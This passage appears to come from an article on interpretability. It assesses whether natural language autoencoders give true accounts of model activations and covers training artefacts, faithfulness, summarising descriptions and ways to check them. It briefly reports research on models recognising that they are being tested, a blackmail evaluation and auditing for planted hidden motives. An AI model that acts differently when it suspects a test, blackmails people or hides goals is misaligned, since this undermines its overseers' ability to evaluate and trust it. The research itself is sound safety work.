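The autoencoder that started from falsehoods ended up with almost the same score, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible.

The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a few true fragments supply most of the information the reconstructor uses. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the passage's last words correctly. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the snippet about the last token reached 0.67, which supports this explanation. The other is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If false descriptions of recipes tend to mention dogs, the reconstructor can learn that "dogs" means a recipe, so the claim helps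 with reconstruction even though it would mislead a person.

The same study also had Claude end every warm-start description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". Training removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training therefore seems to keep claims that help the reconstructor and remove the rest, regardless of whether they are true.

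These tests used a small, fairly old model and little training data. Claims from Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 were true far more often than those from either autoencoder in the table, even though its FVE was only 0.61. The method therefore looks better for large models, but this result is also more evidence that FVE doesn't measure truth.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

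*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this problem is built into the method. A description only has to identify an activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, so they would score equally if the reconstructor needed only the idea of Texas. But only "the state where Dallas is" shows a reader how the model gets from Dallas to Austin.

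A false part of an explanation can also go undetected when another part is true. Suppose a description reads "responds to words like 'sorry'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". If the part about "sorry" is enough to rebuild the activation, the part about bad news could be wrong without lowering the score. An intervention could expose the mistake, as swapping Texas for California tested the claim about Dallas. Šekrst and Geld add that even a successful edit can be interpreted in more than one way. The experiment with odd numbers shows that the activations affected the model's choice, but they might have represented the instructions rather than a belief about rewards.

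Lek and colleagues also found that the squared error can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. The description "horizontal" rules out two of these, but the other two also average to $(0,0)$, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation, such as $(0.6,\,0.5)$, and has to remove the noise. "Horizontal" now helps because it rules out $(0,1)$. On three models, this kept much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. But it still rewards predicting activations, and a false claim can improve those predictions.

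Bazzani and Mossing reward true claims directly by having an AI judge check them against the text. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate and did little harm on most other tests. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which makes sense because a vague claim is hard to prove false. The judge also can't check claims about what the model is thinking.

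### An interpreter that nobody can read

The verbalizer is a language model of the same size as the one it describes, and people can't read its workings either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a particular phrase. The verbalizer might also draw its own inferences and describe things that the activation doesn't contain.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes whether a claim is true from whether it is grounded in the activation, since a lucky guess can be true without being grounded. To test for grounding, researchers change a single claim, for example from "Russian" to "French", and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks, earlier verbalizers seemed to add nothing to what a model could learn from the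 input text alone.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read descriptions for their themes, give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, and treat the results as hypotheses. This approach worked well when researchers investigated why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. References to Russian kept appearing in the descriptions long before the model switched languages, which led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They found examples in which a foreign-language prompt had been translated into English but its answer had not, so they could confirm the fault without relying on the autoencoder.

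Šekrst and Geld object that the advice works best where people need it least. When a real model has a hidden goal, there is no known answer to check a hypothesis against, so the hypothesis may remain unconfirmed.

Whether someone can test a claim is a better guide to how far to trust it than the complexity of the tool behind it. Some suggest trusting a tool less the more complicated it is. That is reasonable when nobody can test what the tool reports, but simple tools can mislead too. One researcher read a small model's weights directly and concluded that it had learned to match brackets, though a few test sentences suggested that it only kept track of the most recent bracket.

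### Cutting the account down again

A person who uses an AI interpreter gets a shortened version of descriptions that are already approximate. The verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation could produce about 5 million tokens. A person would need around 250 hours to read them, so someone, usually another AI, has to shorten the descriptions.

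Anthropic used a second model to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised that it was in a test. For each response, the second model read descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations at 50 random tokens and flagged the response if any of them indicated awareness of a test. It flagged responses to 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These figures are easy to use, but they leave a lot out. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, this method detected less awareness than the model openly expressed in its writing, apparently because 50 tokens from a long response often missed the relevant passage. A high figure is also ambiguous because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the activations might reflect only that a prompt looks artificial.

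Shortening the descriptions themselves loses information too. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues condensed them to two or three sentences, the FVE dropped substantially.

Instead of shortening the account, one can try to teach the reader. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts in the activations of AlphaZero, which plays better than any person. They kept concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find AlphaZero's moves in puzzles that illustrated the concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new puzzles:

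| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved without anyone having to put the concepts into words. In the 2025 journal version, Schut and colleagues rightly call the study preliminary. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per round for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth improved by only one puzzle. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Even afterwards, the players missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves on average, and few people learn chess as well as a world champion.

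In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for concepts that machines have and people lack. A good word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. It could shorten an explanation for anyone who had learned it, much as a name for sums that stop at a ceiling shortened the account of the capped adder. They taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. This demonstration shows that a new word can give someone control over a model. But people already understand length and variety, so it does not show whether they could learn a word for a concept that only machines have.

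### Relying on understanding that people don't share

People can use AlphaZero's moves without understanding them, because the result of the game shows whether the moves were good. Similarly, people can come to trust an AI's account of a neural network if it leads to something they can check for themselves.

One such check is prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where a small change to a prompt did or didn't change a model's behaviour. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 when the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict the effects of such changes. It was no more accurate with descriptions from a natural language autoencoder or features from a sparse autoencoder than with the conversation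 alone.

The descriptions usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they contained an explicit claim that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that actually made a difference. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) likewise found that rebuilding activations more accurately doesn't necessarily make it easier to reconstruct behaviour. On current evidence, these tools are better at suggesting what information a model is representing than at explaining why it acts as it does.

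Edits are a stronger check, and in the rhyme experiment they worked about half the time. That is good evidence that the activations had something to do with the rhyme, but the edits are too unreliable for controlling a model.

Proofs require the least trust in the AI, because a simple program can check each step even if the AI that wrote the proof is dishonest or impossible to understand. An AI could therefore search for accuracy guarantees like those researchers have proved for tiny transformers, even if its proofs used concepts that no person could follow. People would still have to understand the statement it proved, and someone would have to define a property like "has no hidden goal" precisely enough to prove.

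An interpreter that is usually wrong can still be useful if its answers are easy to check. If each of 20 independent audits has a 13% chance of finding a model's hidden motive, there is a 94% chance that at least one will find it, compared with 46% if each has a 3% chance. But someone has to recognise the right answer among 20 reports, most of them wrong. That was easy in Anthropic's game because the researchers had planted the motive themselves.
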